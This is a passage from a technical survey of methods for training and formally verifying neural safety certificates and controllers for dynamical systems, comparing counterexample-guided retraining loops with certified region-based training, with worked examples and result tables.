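The evidence that these extra points help is indirect. Peruffo and colleagues started with 500 to 1,000 samples, while an earlier method that sampled uniformly used between 65,000 and about 2.1 million on the same problems. The largest reduction was on an obstacle avoidance problem, where 500 samples were enough. However, the loop needed only one round there. The first certificate was already valid and there were no counterexamples to add, so the extra points cannot explain that reduction.

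Edwards and colleagues compared two versions of Fossil on two barrier certificate problems, with ten runs of each. The success rate rose from 40% to 100% on one and from 50% to 100% on the other, and the mean time on the harder problem fell from 102 to 14 seconds. They attribute the gains to a better loss function, better communication between the learner and the verifier, and better software, without separating their effects. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) found that Fossil often needed many rounds even with the extra points, and each round can take up to 1,000 passes through the training data.

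Yarbrough and colleagues' tool took 11 seconds on a pendulum with a neural controller, while Fossil took 703. Fossil was faster on a three-dimensional epidemic model, taking 2.6 seconds compared with 7.0. The two tools use different networks and verifiers, so these times cannot show which way of choosing points is better.

Mandal and colleagues ran their loop with and without the fixed values on a spacecraft docking task. For one set of starting positions, all five runs with fixed values produced a verified certificate, in two hours on average. None of the five runs without them produced one within the 12-hour limit. Both versions sampled points near each counterexample, so the comparison supports fixing known values but does not measure the benefit of the nearby samples.

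### Safe states near the counterexamples

If only false acceptances are added, the retrained network can still reject too many safe states. Suppose that, at a speed of 1.0, the safe training state nearest to the false acceptance at 0.53 radians has a lean of 0.45. The network's boundary can then fall anywhere between 0.45 and 0.53 and still fit every label. With a boundary at 0.46, the network would reject all the safe states between 0.46 and 0.518.

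A few more calls to the oracle can narrow this gap. The midpoint, 0.49, is safe, and halving the remaining gap three more times shows that 0.51 is safe, 0.52 is unsafe and 0.515 is safe. A network that also fits these four labels must place its boundary between 0.515 and 0.52, so it misses almost no safe states at this speed. In more dimensions, this search has to be repeated in several directions.

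Phan and colleagues' falsifier finds both false acceptances and missed safe states, but keeps only the false acceptances for retraining. On a powertrain model, missed safe states rose from 0.48% to 2.89% of the test set.

The same problem can affect certificates. Mandal and colleagues accept a state when V(x) is at most β, and V must then fall at every step until the system reaches its goal. This applies only to accepted states, so a network can satisfy the requirement by raising V above β almost everywhere. They warn that this may happen when the training data contain too few of the starting states that the certificate has to accept. They remedy this by adding more of these states and some of their neighbours.

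The table lists the likely effect of each choice, assuming that the network fits the new points.

| Choice | False acceptances | Missed safe states | Sign that it was the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label unknown states unsafe | Fall | Rise | A slower oracle finds that most of a random handful are safe |
| Refine the oracle | Fall | Fall or stay low | Most states stay undecided despite much more computation |
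| Drop unknown states | May remain | Little change | The falsifier keeps returning to the same undecided states |
| Use a soft label or lower weight | Depend on the threshold and nearby labels | Depend on the threshold and nearby labels | A small change in threshold flips the whole group |
| Add the centre of an unproved box | Fall only if the centre is a real violation | Rise if training forces the network to reject a safe centre | Evaluation shows no violation at the centre |
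| Add the worst point an attack finds | Fall near that point | May rise nearby | The next counterexample is right beside the last one |
| Add many samples from the box | Fall if some are real violations | Little change if each has its own label | No sample fails, but the verifier later finds a counterexample |
| Copy a counterexample's label to a cloud | Fall | Rise near the true boundary | The oracle finds safe states in the cloud |
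| Label each cloud point separately | Fall | Little change | New counterexamples keep appearing inside the cloud |
| Add only false acceptances | Fall | Rise | The share of safe states missed grows each round |

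## Retraining on points until no failure is found

Published retraining loops differ in how they search and when they call the verifier, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. Train the network.
2. Search for failures with a cheap method.
3. Confirm each failure and put it in a buffer, a store of extra training points.
4. Retrain the network on the buffer, with or without the original data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has found nothing for a set number of rounds.
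6. Call the verifier. A proof ends the loop. A counterexample goes into the buffer, and the loop returns to step 4. If the verifier reaches no decision, split the undecided regions, try a stronger verifier or continue without a proof.
7. Stop at a limit on rounds or time, and record whether the final network has a proof.

The falsifier loop of Phan and colleagues has no step 6, so it can run out of failures but cannot end with a proof.

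### Choices within the loop

A few counterexamples carry little weight in a large training set, such as the 100,000 fixed states that Wang and colleagues use for their pendulum. Yang and colleagues avoid this by averaging over the counterexamples in a separate loss term, which keeps its full weight even if there is only one counterexample.

Engineers also have to decide how long to keep old counterexamples. Discarding them saves time, but later updates may bring the same failures back, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Clement and colleagues check the stored counterexamples against the current network before each update and train only on those that still fail.

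Most loops fine-tune the network, continuing from its current weights instead of training afresh. Yang and colleagues pre-train for 100,000 iterations, then fine-tune at a third of the original learning rate. On their hardest task, a robot arm, 14 of the verifier's 15 runs failed to produce a proof. Training afresh after each failure would have added 1.4 million iterations, compared with 25,200 for all the fine-tuning.

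The best time to call the verifier depends on how long each call takes. Wang and colleagues call it every 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Yang and colleagues wait until their gradient search finds almost no counterexamples, because the search starts from 1,000 states at once, while a verifier call yields only one counterexample. Their final verification took 0.5 to 312 seconds, depending on the task, so an early call can waste several minutes.

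In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) found that a gradient-based falsifier was about ten times faster than the verifier on a classifier of handwritten digits. Repairs that called the verifier only when the falsifier found no more failures finished much sooner than repairs that used the verifier throughout.

### Branch and bound in the training loop

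Wang and colleagues skip the cheap search and take all their new points from the verifier. Their certificate h accepts a state when h(x) ≥ 0. Let ρ(x) be the distance from x to the edge of the allowed region, positive inside and negative outside. Each allowed state contributes

| min{ ρ(x) − h(x),  max over u of [∇h(x) · ẋ] + γh(x) − λ } |

to the loss, where u is the control input, and each forbidden state contributes

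max{ h(x) + λ, 0 }

The margin λ is 0.05 and γ is 0.5. For allowed states, ρ − h ≥ 0 keeps h from exceeding the distance to the limit, and the other quantity is the forward invariance condition minus the margin. Safety only requires both quantities to be non-negative, but the loss pushes the smaller one to exactly zero. This enlarges the accepted region by raising h about as far as the conditions permit. For forbidden states, the penalty is zero once h is below −0.05.

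The verifier splits a forbidden box if the upper bound on h is above zero, and an allowed box if the lower bound on the invariance condition is below zero. If a box is still unproved at the minimum size, its centre is added to the training data.

For their pendulum, Wang and colleagues first trained a network for 200 epochs without the verifier. Tests on a dense grid showed that the network broke the invariance condition in places. They then resumed training with the verifier in the loop, and the verifier returned a proof after 240 epochs.

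This loop took 1,214 seconds. Two alternatives were faster but gave no proof: a conventional solver that computes the safe region on a grid took 104 seconds, and a network trained from a hand-picked safe region took 585. On a test grid of a million states, the solver's result violated the invariance condition at about 64 states and that network's result at about 13, while the verified network had no violations.

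Wang and colleagues compare the sizes of the accepted regions only in a figure. Theirs is larger than the one trained from a hand-picked region and smaller than the grid solver's. They describe it as close to the largest possible, but without numbers, readers can't tell what share of the safe states it misses.

A second experiment shows a drawback of excluding safe states. A simulated robot learned by trial and error to reach a goal among obstacles, and the certificate corrected any action that would break the invariance condition. The robot never hit an obstacle in training runs with the certificate, but it did in several runs without it. With the certificate, the robot earned more reward at the start but settled at a lower level than without it. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower final reward to the accepted region being smaller than the largest possible one, which restricted exploration.

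### When the centre of an undecided box gives no gradient

The two-neuron ReLU example with the constant 1.2 shows why adding the centres of unproved boxes may not help. In each of the four undecided boxes, the bound is 0.05 but the output at the centre is −0.2. The penalty for forbidden states is then

max{ −0.2 + 0.05, 0 } = 0

Any margin below 0.2 gives the same result, so the four centres contribute no gradient. Unless other training points change the network there, the next verification leaves the same boxes undecided and the loop adds the same centres again. The extra points can also slow down other repairs, because the loss is averaged over all points. Adding 1,000 harmless centres to 1,000 forbidden states halves the weight of every real violation.

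A larger margin, such as 0.3, would produce a gradient because the penalty at each centre would be 0.1. Training could then lower the output there from −0.2 to −0.3. If it did this by changing only the constant, the bound would fall from 0.05 to −0.05 and the proof would succeed. But this change would lower h by 0.1 everywhere, which would also move the edge of the accepted region inwards. Where h has a slope of 1, the region would lose a strip 0.1 wide, which may contain safe states.

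The certified bound for the whole box is positive here, so training on the bound does give a gradient.

The loss for allowed states, by contrast, takes an absolute value, so it has a gradient unless the smaller quantity is exactly zero, but that gradient may push the wrong way. Suppose the smaller quantity is the invariance condition, which holds at a centre with 0.15 to spare. Subtracting the margin leaves 0.10, and training pushes this towards zero. The condition then holds with less to spare, which makes the box harder to prove.

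Wang and colleagues do not report how many of their added centres were real violations. Their pendulum run ended in a proof, so any centres that were not violations did not prevent the loop from succeeding, but they may have slowed it.

### Gradient search before verification

Yang and colleagues search for confirmed counterexamples and call the verifier late. Their pre-training fits the equation

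V(x) = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ max{ h(x), V(f(x)) }

where h is the safety measure again, f(x) is the next state and γ is a discount factor of 0.9 (not the γ of Wang and colleagues). The discount makes training stable, but it also makes the accepted region too large. Take a state that is inside the limit by 0.5 and whose successors all exceed it by 0.05. The exact value is 0.05, so the state is unsafe. The discounted value is 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.005, so the network accepts it. Even a perfect fit to this equation can therefore contain false acceptances that fine-tuning has to remove.

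Fine-tuning uses two losses. For a state x that is over the limit but accepted, the loss is −V(x), which pushes V up until the network rejects the state. For a state x that breaks forward invariance, the loss is V(f(x)) − V(x). Suppose V is −0.1 at such a state and 0.2 at its successor, so the loss is 0.3. Training could reduce the loss to 0.1 by raising the two values to 0.3 and 0.4. This removes the violation, but only because the network now rejects both states. If both are safe, the network misses one more safe state than before. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be one reason accepted regions shrink.

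To counteract the shrinkage, they add a term that lowers V at "entering states". These states respect the limit and have an accepted successor, but the network rejects them. If the successor is safe, so is the entering state. But the successor hasn't yet been proven safe, so the term can also lead the network to accept unsafe states, which later rounds have to remove.

This table gives the true feasible rate with and without the extra term on four of their nine tasks:

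| Task | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 85.6% | 96.2% |
| Point Mass | 18.0% | 59.4% |
| Cart Pole | 1.4% | 40.4% |
| Robot Arm | 0.0% | 40.3% |

On Robot Arm, fine-tuning took 25,200 iterations with the term and only 3,500 without it, but the shorter run ended with an empty region. A loop may finish quickly because it has excluded most of the safe states, so the number of iterations means little without the true feasible rate.

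Yang and colleagues also changed the search for counterexamples. Most of these lie along the edge of the accepted region, but ordinary gradient search moves straight towards that edge and gets stuck there. Their version turns as it approaches the edge so that it can continue along it. On Cart Pole, this reduced fine-tuning from 62,600 iterations to 2,400. On Robot Arm, neither of the two older search methods finished within 100,000 iterations.

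A third change adds a penalty during pre-training that encourages the network to activate the same neurons for nearby states. This makes the proof easier because the verifier has fewer linear pieces to examine. For a simulated quadrotor, the final proof time fell from more than two hours to 2.9 seconds.

With all three changes, the loop produced a proof on every task, with true feasible rates between 40% and 96%. On Robot Arm, the rate fell quickly at first, when each round removed many counterexamples, and changed little once the search found almost none and the verifier took over. The losses therefore came mostly from the search stage, which takes little compute and where simulation can easily measure how each update affects safe states.

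### Enumerating the failing regions

Clement and colleagues start from the loop of Yang and colleagues and replace the gradient search. Their concern is that such a search covers only the neighbourhood of its starting points. It can find nothing while failures remain elsewhere, and the loop then calls the slow verifier too soon. Instead of looking for single failures, they estimate which regions contain them:

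1. Sample states from the whole state space and evaluate whether each breaks constraint satisfaction or forward invariance.
2. Train a set of randomised decision trees to separate failing states from the rest. Each tree divides the state space into boxes.
3. Keep the boxes that the trees consistently classify as failing. Together they should cover a chosen share of the failing volume, such as 95%, with high confidence.
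4. Draw new states from these boxes, evaluate them again and fine-tune on the ones that really fail.

If this yields too few failures, the algorithm tries small changes to earlier ones. After a set number of rounds without any failure, it calls the verifier.

In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues sample n states from a box-shaped region. If the property holds at all of them, then with confidence 1 − Rⁿ it holds in at least a fraction R of the box. With 299 samples, one can be 95% confident that the property holds in at least 99% of the box, though the remaining 1% could still contain a failure. If the property fails at every sample, they classify the box as unsafe, and if the results are mixed, they split it.

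When the verifier is inconclusive, Clement and colleagues' algorithm continues training. At the iteration limit, it returns the current network with or without a proof, so users have to check how the run ended. After an inconclusive call, the published pseudocode also does not reset its count of rounds in which the search found nothing. If the next search finds nothing either, the algorithm calls the verifier again on an unchanged network, probably with the same result.

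The study compares the two loops on four of Yang and colleagues' tasks and on RoboRacer, a small racing car that has to avoid obstacles. All certificates have two layers of 32 neurons. Clement and colleagues tuned both methods with the same budget and ran each from three random starting points. Arrows in this table run from the baseline to enumeration:

| Task (dimensions) | True feasible rate, baseline | True feasible rate, enumeration | Mean verifier calls | Mean total time (seconds) |
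|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 96.94 ± 0.15% | 97.39 ± 0.35% | 1.0 → 1.0 | 219 → 108 |
| Unicycle (3) | 94.26 ± 1.15% | 94.59 ± 0.73% | 1.3 → 1.0 | 5,793 → 1,287 |
| RoboRacer (4) | timed out | 61.62 ± 10.47% | – → 6.3 | timed out → 1,729 |
| Cart Pole (4) | 45.94 ± 4.70% | 45.02 ± 4.81% | 4.7 → 2.0 | 8,326 → 1,970 |
| Robot Arm (6) | 49.02 ± 8.29% | 69.87 ± 2.21% | 9.0 → 7.0 | 7,955 → 1,732 |

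The largest gain is on Robot Arm, where the share of missed safe states fell from about 51% to 30%. On Cart Pole the true feasible rate fell by 0.92 percentage points, which contradicts the abstract's claim of larger certified regions on all benchmarks. That drop is much smaller than the spread between runs, so it does not show that enumeration is worse there. Clement and colleagues suggest that axis-aligned boxes fit the curved edges of the Cart Pole region poorly. The gains on Pendulum and Unicycle are less than half a percentage point.

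Enumeration took less total time on every task, but the final proof was not always faster. On Robot Arm, the proof took 69.5 seconds instead of 47.0, possibly because the accepted region was larger.

The times vary widely between runs. The baseline's Robot Arm time has a standard deviation of 10,340 seconds, which is larger than its mean. Two runs of about 2,000 seconds and one of nearly 20,000 would give these figures, in which case enumeration's main benefit would be avoiding an occasional very slow run. The standard deviation could not be this large if all three runs had ended within the study's time limit of 150 minutes (9,000 seconds), so the limit cannot have applied to every run as a whole.

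It is also unclear how strong the baseline was. Clement and colleagues describe its search as projected gradient descent, the kind of method that Yang and colleagues had improved on. In their own paper, Yang and colleagues report about 255 seconds for Cart Pole and 859 for Robot Arm, including the final proof. Both are faster than enumeration, although the regions were smaller, with true feasible rates of about 40%. The size of the speed-up is uncertain because the computers and settings differ and the two papers may not count the same steps.

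A separate test compares enumeration with random sampling, using the same buffer, updates and verification schedule. On Pendulum, random sampling needed 1,934 iterations on average to produce a proof, and enumeration needed 1,563. On Robot Arm, random sampling produced no proof within 5,000 iterations, while enumeration needed 2,129 and reached a true feasible rate of 69.14%. This test is better evidence for enumeration than the comparison of total times, because only the source of the new points differs.

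Clement and colleagues also repeated the Pendulum test with a larger network and with the verifier α,β-CROWN. With 64 neurons per layer, enumeration needed 496 iterations and gradient search needed 965. With α,β-CROWN, they needed 609 and 906. For the smaller network, enumeration's advantage with α,β-CROWN was well within the spread between runs.

### Whether the loop has to end

None of these loops comes with a guarantee that it will end in a proof. Boetius and colleagues studied the question by writing repair as an optimisation problem:

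minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in X

Here θ stands for the network's weights, J measures how well the network does its original task, and g(θ, x) ≥ 0 means that the property holds at input x. The region X contains infinitely many inputs, so the loop enforces the property only on a growing list of counterexamples. Each round finds weights for which the property holds at every input on the list, then the verifier searches for a new violation.

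If this loop ends, its result is also a solution of the full problem, so no nearby weights that satisfy the property have a lower J. Whether it must end depends on the model and the verifier:

| Case | Must the loop end? |
|---|---|
| Model linear in its input, bounded region with flat sides | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, linear property, box-shaped region | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded region | Unknown |
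| Neural network, unbounded region | No |
| Any model, if the verifier may return any counterexample it likes | No |

A linear model takes its lowest value on a box at a corner, so the worst violation is always at a corner. Once a corner is on the list, the model satisfies the property there in every later round. A six-dimensional box has 2⁶ = 64 corners, so the verifier can find a violation at most 64 times. In a network with several layers, the worst violation can be anywhere inside the box and can move after each update, so this argument no longer works.

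A model with one weight, θ, is enough to produce the case in the last row of the table. Suppose the model outputs θ − x, which must be at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1. The smallest θ that works is 1. Each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest counterexample. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, the loop finishes after one repair. Another verifier might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and continue towards 1/2 without reaching it. The loop then never ends, because θ stays below 1/2.

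Boetius and colleagues did not find this to be a practical problem in their experiments. They compared a verifier that stops at the first counterexample with one that always finds the worst. Retraining on the worst counterexamples often took fewer rounds, but finding them took so long that stopping early was usually faster overall on the aircraft control and digit recognition networks.

The certificate loops in this section work on bounded state spaces, so at best they belong to the unknown case. The theory also assumes that the updated network satisfies the property at every point on the list, which gradient training does not guarantee. The loop of Wang and colleagues departs further from the theory because it also adds unconfirmed points.

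### Deadlock

Sometimes fixing one point breaks another, and the loop makes no progress. Take a certificate with a single weight, V(x) = ax, that has to accept both x = 1 and x = −1 with a margin of 0.1. Accepting x = 1 requires a ≤ −0.1, and accepting x = −1 requires a ≥ 0.1. If training uses only the latest counterexample, a flips back and forth. If it uses both, the total penalty is

max{ a + 0.1, 0 } + max{ −a + 0.1, 0 }

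which never falls below 0.2. More training or more copies of the two points cannot help, but a larger network can. Two ReLU neurons are enough to represent V(x) = −|x|, which is −1 at both points.

A penalty that stays above zero on a fixed set of points can therefore mean that the network is too small, a label is wrong or training is stuck. If the penalty reaches zero but old failures return later, forgetting is the more likely cause, and keeping the old points in the buffer should help.

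Training can deadlock even when the network is large enough. To check forward invariance, Wang and colleagues have to pick the control input that best keeps the pendulum safe. They would normally use the slope of h, but early in training this slope can be wrong, so the network trains on the wrong input and may get stuck. They therefore train a second network to choose the input, by simulating one step ahead and picking the option with the best predicted outcome.

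Yang and colleagues describe four ways their loop can fail. The search may keep finding counterexamples, so that verification never starts. The search may find none while the verifier keeps finding them, which means the search is too weak. Verification may run out of time. Finally, the accepted region may shrink to nothing, which the verifier cannot detect.

### Failure points compared with more ordinary data

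Targeted points are not always better than a larger ordinary training set. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested this in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). They used TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway, using a network to estimate its position from a camera image. In each 30-second simulation, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and then stay there.

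The original network succeeded in 55% of about 4,000 runs. Many failures happened in the early morning, when strong shadows were visible or where another runway crossed. Fremont and colleagues then generated a new training set of the same size with a wide mix of positions, times and weather. A network trained on this set succeeded in 82% of runs.

Starting from this improved network, they added 20% more images and trained for another 20 epochs. They tried three kinds of extra images:

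| Extra images | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| More of the same general mix | 85% |
| Drawn from conditions where the network tended to fail | 82% |
| Only the runway crossing | 73% |

Retraining on failure-focused images worked no better than retraining on ordinary ones, and retraining on images of the crossing made the network worse. Fremont and colleagues concluded that iterative retraining had no advantage over generating a larger training set from scratch. The best result, 86%, came from a network trained on a new set of the original size that gave more weight to the crossing and the start of the runway, but this network did worse than its predecessors on the rest of the runway.

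The study reports one success rate for each variant, with no spread between training runs, so the difference between 82% and 85% may be chance. The fall to 73% is less likely to be. Plausibly, training on so many images of one place overwrote some of what the network had learned about the others. Similarly, if a network classifies states as safe or unsafe, retraining it on a buffer full of unsafe states from one area could make it reject safe states elsewhere.

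The objection applies mainly when failures are common and new data is easy to collect. With 18% of runs failing, any large random sample contains plenty of failures, so searching for them adds little. But if failures fill one millionth of the state space, 100,000 random states have only about a 10% chance of including even one, and a single remaining failure is enough to prevent a proof. TaxiNet did not need a proof from a verifier. The Robot Arm test of Clement and colleagues is closer to this case, and random sampling did not produce a certificate there within the iteration limit.

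## Training on whole undecided regions

When retraining on points has nothing left to correct but some boxes are still undecided, the alternative is to train on the certified bound itself. Let g(x) be the amount by which the network violates the required property at x, so that the property holds where g(x) ≤ 0, and let ḡ(B) be a certified upper bound on g over a box B. The two losses are:

point loss = sum over points x of max{ g(x), 0 }

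region loss = sum over boxes B of max{ ḡ(B), 0 }

If the boxes cover the whole domain, a region loss of zero is a proof.

In the two-neuron ReLU example, g is the output f. These are the values for one box of width 0.25 in the right half, with three choices of the constant:

| Constant | Output in the box | Point loss | Interval bound | Region loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
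| 1.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |

To see how training reduces the region loss, write the network as a · ReLU(x + 1) − b · ReLU(x) − c. For a box from l to u, the interval bound is

a(u + 1) − b · l − c

This is an ordinary formula in the weights, so training can lower it by reducing a or by increasing b or c.

### An early version with bounded violations

Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, used a region loss to retrain controllers that steer a rectangular robot through two rooms joined by a corridor. They divided the robot's positions and orientations into boxes. For each box, they used interval bounds to enclose every state the robot could reach in one step, and the loss penalised any part of this enclosure outside the boxes known to be safe. They split a box if too much of its enclosure lay outside those safe boxes, and merged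 boxes where the finer division was no longer needed. One controller needed 6,990 boxes, compared with at least 14,000 for a uniform grid.

After 50 rounds, the volume outside the safe boxes had fallen by 84.6%, 54.4% and 30.9% for the three controllers. Because some of that volume remained in every case, none of the controllers was proven safe, but each had a limit on how large its violations could be.

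All three controllers also became worse at their original task. The task loss, which mainly measures how closely a controller follows the demonstration paths, rose by 6% to 7% (from 3.42 to 3.67, 3.42 to 3.61 and 3.53 to 3.79). Vlantis and colleagues expected this because their training puts safety before progress towards the goal. The increases do not measure missed safe states, since a controller does not accept or reject states.

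### Certified training with branch and bound

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train a controller together with a Lyapunov function V. Their method, CT-BaB, accepts a state when V(x) < ρ, with ρ fixed at 1. For every accepted state x, the next state x′ must satisfy

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x), with x′ still inside the domain

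where κ is a small positive constant. V then shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step, so the system stays in the accepted region and settles at its resting point. This is a stronger guarantee than safety alone. The violation is

g(x) = min{ ρ − V(x),  max{ V(x′) − (1 − κ) V(x), 0 } + d(x′) }

where d(x′) measures how far x′ lies outside the domain. If the network rejects x, then ρ − V(x) is at most zero and so is g. If it accepts x, g is at most zero only when both requirements hold.

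Training goes through these steps:

1. Cover the domain with a grid of boxes, between about 12,000 and 58,000 depending on the system.
2. Compute ḡ for each box by linear bound propagation. Every operation in this calculation is differentiable, so training can work out how each weight affects the bound.
3. Attack each box with ten steps of projected gradient descent to find the worst violation it can.
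4. Update the weights to reduce the average over all boxes of

   max{ ḡ(B) + ε, 0 } + λ · max{ g(x_B) + ε, 0 }

   plus a term for the size of the region. Here x_B is the point the attack found, and ε and λ are both 0.0001.
5. After each pass through the data, split every unproved box in two. To choose the dimension, compute the loss of the two halves for each possible split and keep the lowest total.
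6. Once training has converged, run the verifier α,β-CROWN on the final boxes and let it split them further where necessary.

The attack term is a point loss, so CT-BaB combines point and region training. The attack term helps remove real counterexamples early, which leaves the region loss to make the rest provable.

As an example of step 5, suppose halving a box's range of angles gives bounds of 0.03 and −0.01, and halving its range of speeds gives 0.05 and 0.04. If the attack finds no violations, the total loss is about 0.03 for the angle and 0.09 for the speed, so the method splits the angle. A uniform grid would split both ranges in every box.

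The size term stops training from reducing the loss by rejecting almost every state. Shi and colleagues draw random states from the domain and check what share the network accepts. If the share is below a target, they add a penalty proportional to the average of

max{ V(x) − ρ + ε, 0 }

which lowers V at the rejected states. (This follows their description. The formula printed in the paper has the signs of ρ and ε the other way round.) The penalty switches off when the share reaches the target. They set the target as high as training would tolerate, between 60% and 90% of the domain for the pendulum and path-tracking tasks and 10% for the larger systems.

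The size term applies to random states whether or not they are safe. If the system does not settle from one of these states, the region loss penalizes accepting it. But the controller is also being trained, so it may instead learn to bring the system back from that state.

### How CT-BaB compares with training on counterexamples

The main baseline is a counterexample-guided method that Lujie Yang and others published in 2024 (a different group from the Yang and colleagues of the earlier sections). In this table, arrows run from the baseline to CT-BaB, and total time includes training:

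| System (dimensions) | Verification time | Total time | Growth of certified region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 33 s → 1.8 s | 8.9 min → 1.7 min | 2.1 times |
| Path tracking (2) | 39 s → 3.0 s | 13.1 min → 3.4 min | 1.1 times |
| Pendulum, output feedback (4) | 94 s → 5.3 s | 8.8 min → 11.9 min | 2.0 times |
| 2D quadrotor (6) | 1.1 h → 49 s | 1.24 h → 1.51 h | 16 times |
| 2D quadrotor, output feedback (8) | 8.9 h → 0.8 h | 9.02 h → 2.8 h | 164 times |

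With output feedback, the controller receives only sensor readings, and another network estimates the state. The verifier then has to cover every combination of true state and estimation error, which doubles the number of dimensions for the pendulum.

Verification is faster with CT-BaB on every system, but training often takes longer. On the six-dimensional quadrotor, training took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, and this increase was larger than the time saved in verification. On the eight-dimensional version, CT-BaB was about three times faster overall.

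The certified regions also grew on harder versions of the pendulum and path-tracking tasks, where the controller has less force available. On a cart-pole, the region was about 36 times larger than with a 2023 method. CT-BaB also certified a controller for a six-dimensional drone model, for which neither baseline had a working network.

The 164-fold increase in volume is less dramatic than it looks, because it is equivalent to stretching the region by a factor of about 1.9 in each of its eight dimensions. The new region still covers only about 0.1% of the domain, and the one for the six-dimensional quadrotor covers about 1%, well below the 10% target. These figures do not give the share of missed safe states, because much of the domain may be impossible to recover from.

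Shi and colleagues separately tested one part of their method, the reuse of training boxes in the final verification. Reusing the boxes cut verification time from 144 to 49 seconds on the six-dimensional quadrotor. On the eight-dimensional one, verification took 0.8 hours with the boxes and was unfinished after 12 hours without them. They did not test the region loss separately from the size term, which also differs from the baseline's. The baseline encourages acceptance only at selected states, chosen with the help of a classical controller. Some of the growth in the regions may therefore come from the new size term. They also report a single figure for each system, with no spread between training runs.

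At the end of training, between 0.0007% and 6% of the boxes were still unproved. For the eight-dimensional quadrotor, this was 6% of 20.4 million boxes, or about 1.2 million. The verifier later proved that none of these contained a failure, but it had to examine 2.7 billion boxes in total.

### Zonotopes and exact sets

The looser the bound, the more a region loss has to change a network that may already be correct. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* uses zonotopes, which can give much tighter bounds than intervals. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. The interval from 0.75 to 1, for example, is x = 0.875 + 0.125β. In the ReLU example with the constant 1.2, both neurons depend on the same β:

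(1.875 + 0.125β) − (0.875 + 0.125β) − 1.2 = −0.2

The β cancels, so the bound is exact and the region loss is zero before any training. If a neuron changes phase inside the set, the zonotope is no longer exact and needs an extra direction to cover the error.

The method trains a barrier certificate B, which must be positive throughout the forbidden region, at most zero on a given set of starting states, and decreasing along the system's motion wherever B(x) = 0. Because the surface where B(x) = 0 moves after every update, each iteration splits the state space again, discards the pieces that provably do not touch the surface, and bounds the rate of change of B on the rest. The loss adds up the violations of all three conditions. When it reaches zero, the certificate is proved without a separate verifier.

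This proves that no path from the starting states enters the forbidden region. But the loss has no term that rewards a larger accepted region, so the certificate may reject many safe states outside the starting set. The paper reports run times and success rates but not how many safe states the certificates accept.

The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 test problems with up to nine dimensions, taking between 0.5 and 19 seconds on average. It was faster than Fossil on nine problems and slower on four, although the two tools ran on different computers. The nine-dimensional result needs some caution because the certificate was a single linear layer with no hidden neurons on every problem with four or more dimensions. The largest problem that used hidden neurons had three dimensions. Success also depended on the settings. On one two-dimensional problem, a network with two hidden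 layers succeeded in 90% of runs with one way of splitting the surface, in 40% with another and in none with the other two.

*Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) avoids loose bounds by computing the exact set of outputs as a hybrid zonotope. This is a zonotope with added linear constraints and some multipliers that can only be −1 or 1. Each ReLU neuron contributes one such multiplier, which records whether the neuron is active. The input set can have any shape made of flat-sided pieces, including non-convex shapes.

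Their loss is based on how far the input set would have to shrink before its outputs just touched the forbidden set. Suppose the network computes 2x, takes inputs from −1 to 1, and must not output 1.2 or more. The input set has to shrink to 0.6 of its size, so the loss is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If training changes the network to 1.1x, the set could grow to 1.09 times its size before touching, so the loss is negative and the property holds.

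Finding this factor exactly requires a mixed-integer program, whose solution may stay the same when the weights change slightly. Chung and Kousik therefore train on a relaxed version in which the multipliers can take any value between −1 and 1. The relaxed loss is too pessimistic, but an exact solver checks the real property every five iterations. Training can stop as soon as this check succeeds, even if the relaxed loss is still positive.

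The exact method takes much longer to train larger networks. On a test with two inputs, training took 0.1 seconds for a network of 10 neurons and 48 seconds for one of 240. Computing the gradient took nearly 98% of the training time on the larger network. Doubling the network from 120 to 240 neurons made each iteration about ten times slower. A previous exact method by the same group timed out at 30 neurons.

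### Whether an easier proof means a smaller accepted region

Training can lower the bound on a box by changing the output, which may reject safe states, or by making the bound tighter, which need not. On the domain from −1 to 1, the ReLU example with the constant 1.2 computes exactly the same function as

f(x) = −ReLU(−x) − 0.2

This equals x − 0.2 for negative x and −0.2 otherwise, as before. Interval arithmetic now gives a lower bound of 0 for ReLU(−x), so f is at most −0.2 over the whole domain. The proof needs no splitting, and the verdict on every state stays the same. Gradient training may not find such a rewrite, but the example shows that a network can become easier to verify without missing more safe states.

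CT-BaB provides some experimental support. In all seven comparisons with the main baseline, its networks had a larger certified region and took less time to verify. However, each method also trained its own controller, and a better controller lets the system recover from more states. The larger regions may therefore reflect better control as well as fewer missed safe states. A direct test would keep the controller fixed and compare true feasible rates.

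Chung and Kousik fix the safe region in advance and train only the controller, so the region cannot shrink. In their example, the system has two state variables, position and speed, and the safe region has a dent. The initial controller let the system leave the region. After 625 iterations, or about 13 seconds, the exact check proved that the new controller kept the system inside. This approach gives up no states in the region, but it works only if a suitable controller exists. The method cannot determine whether one does, and it was very sensitive to the learning rate and other settings.

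### When to train on regions

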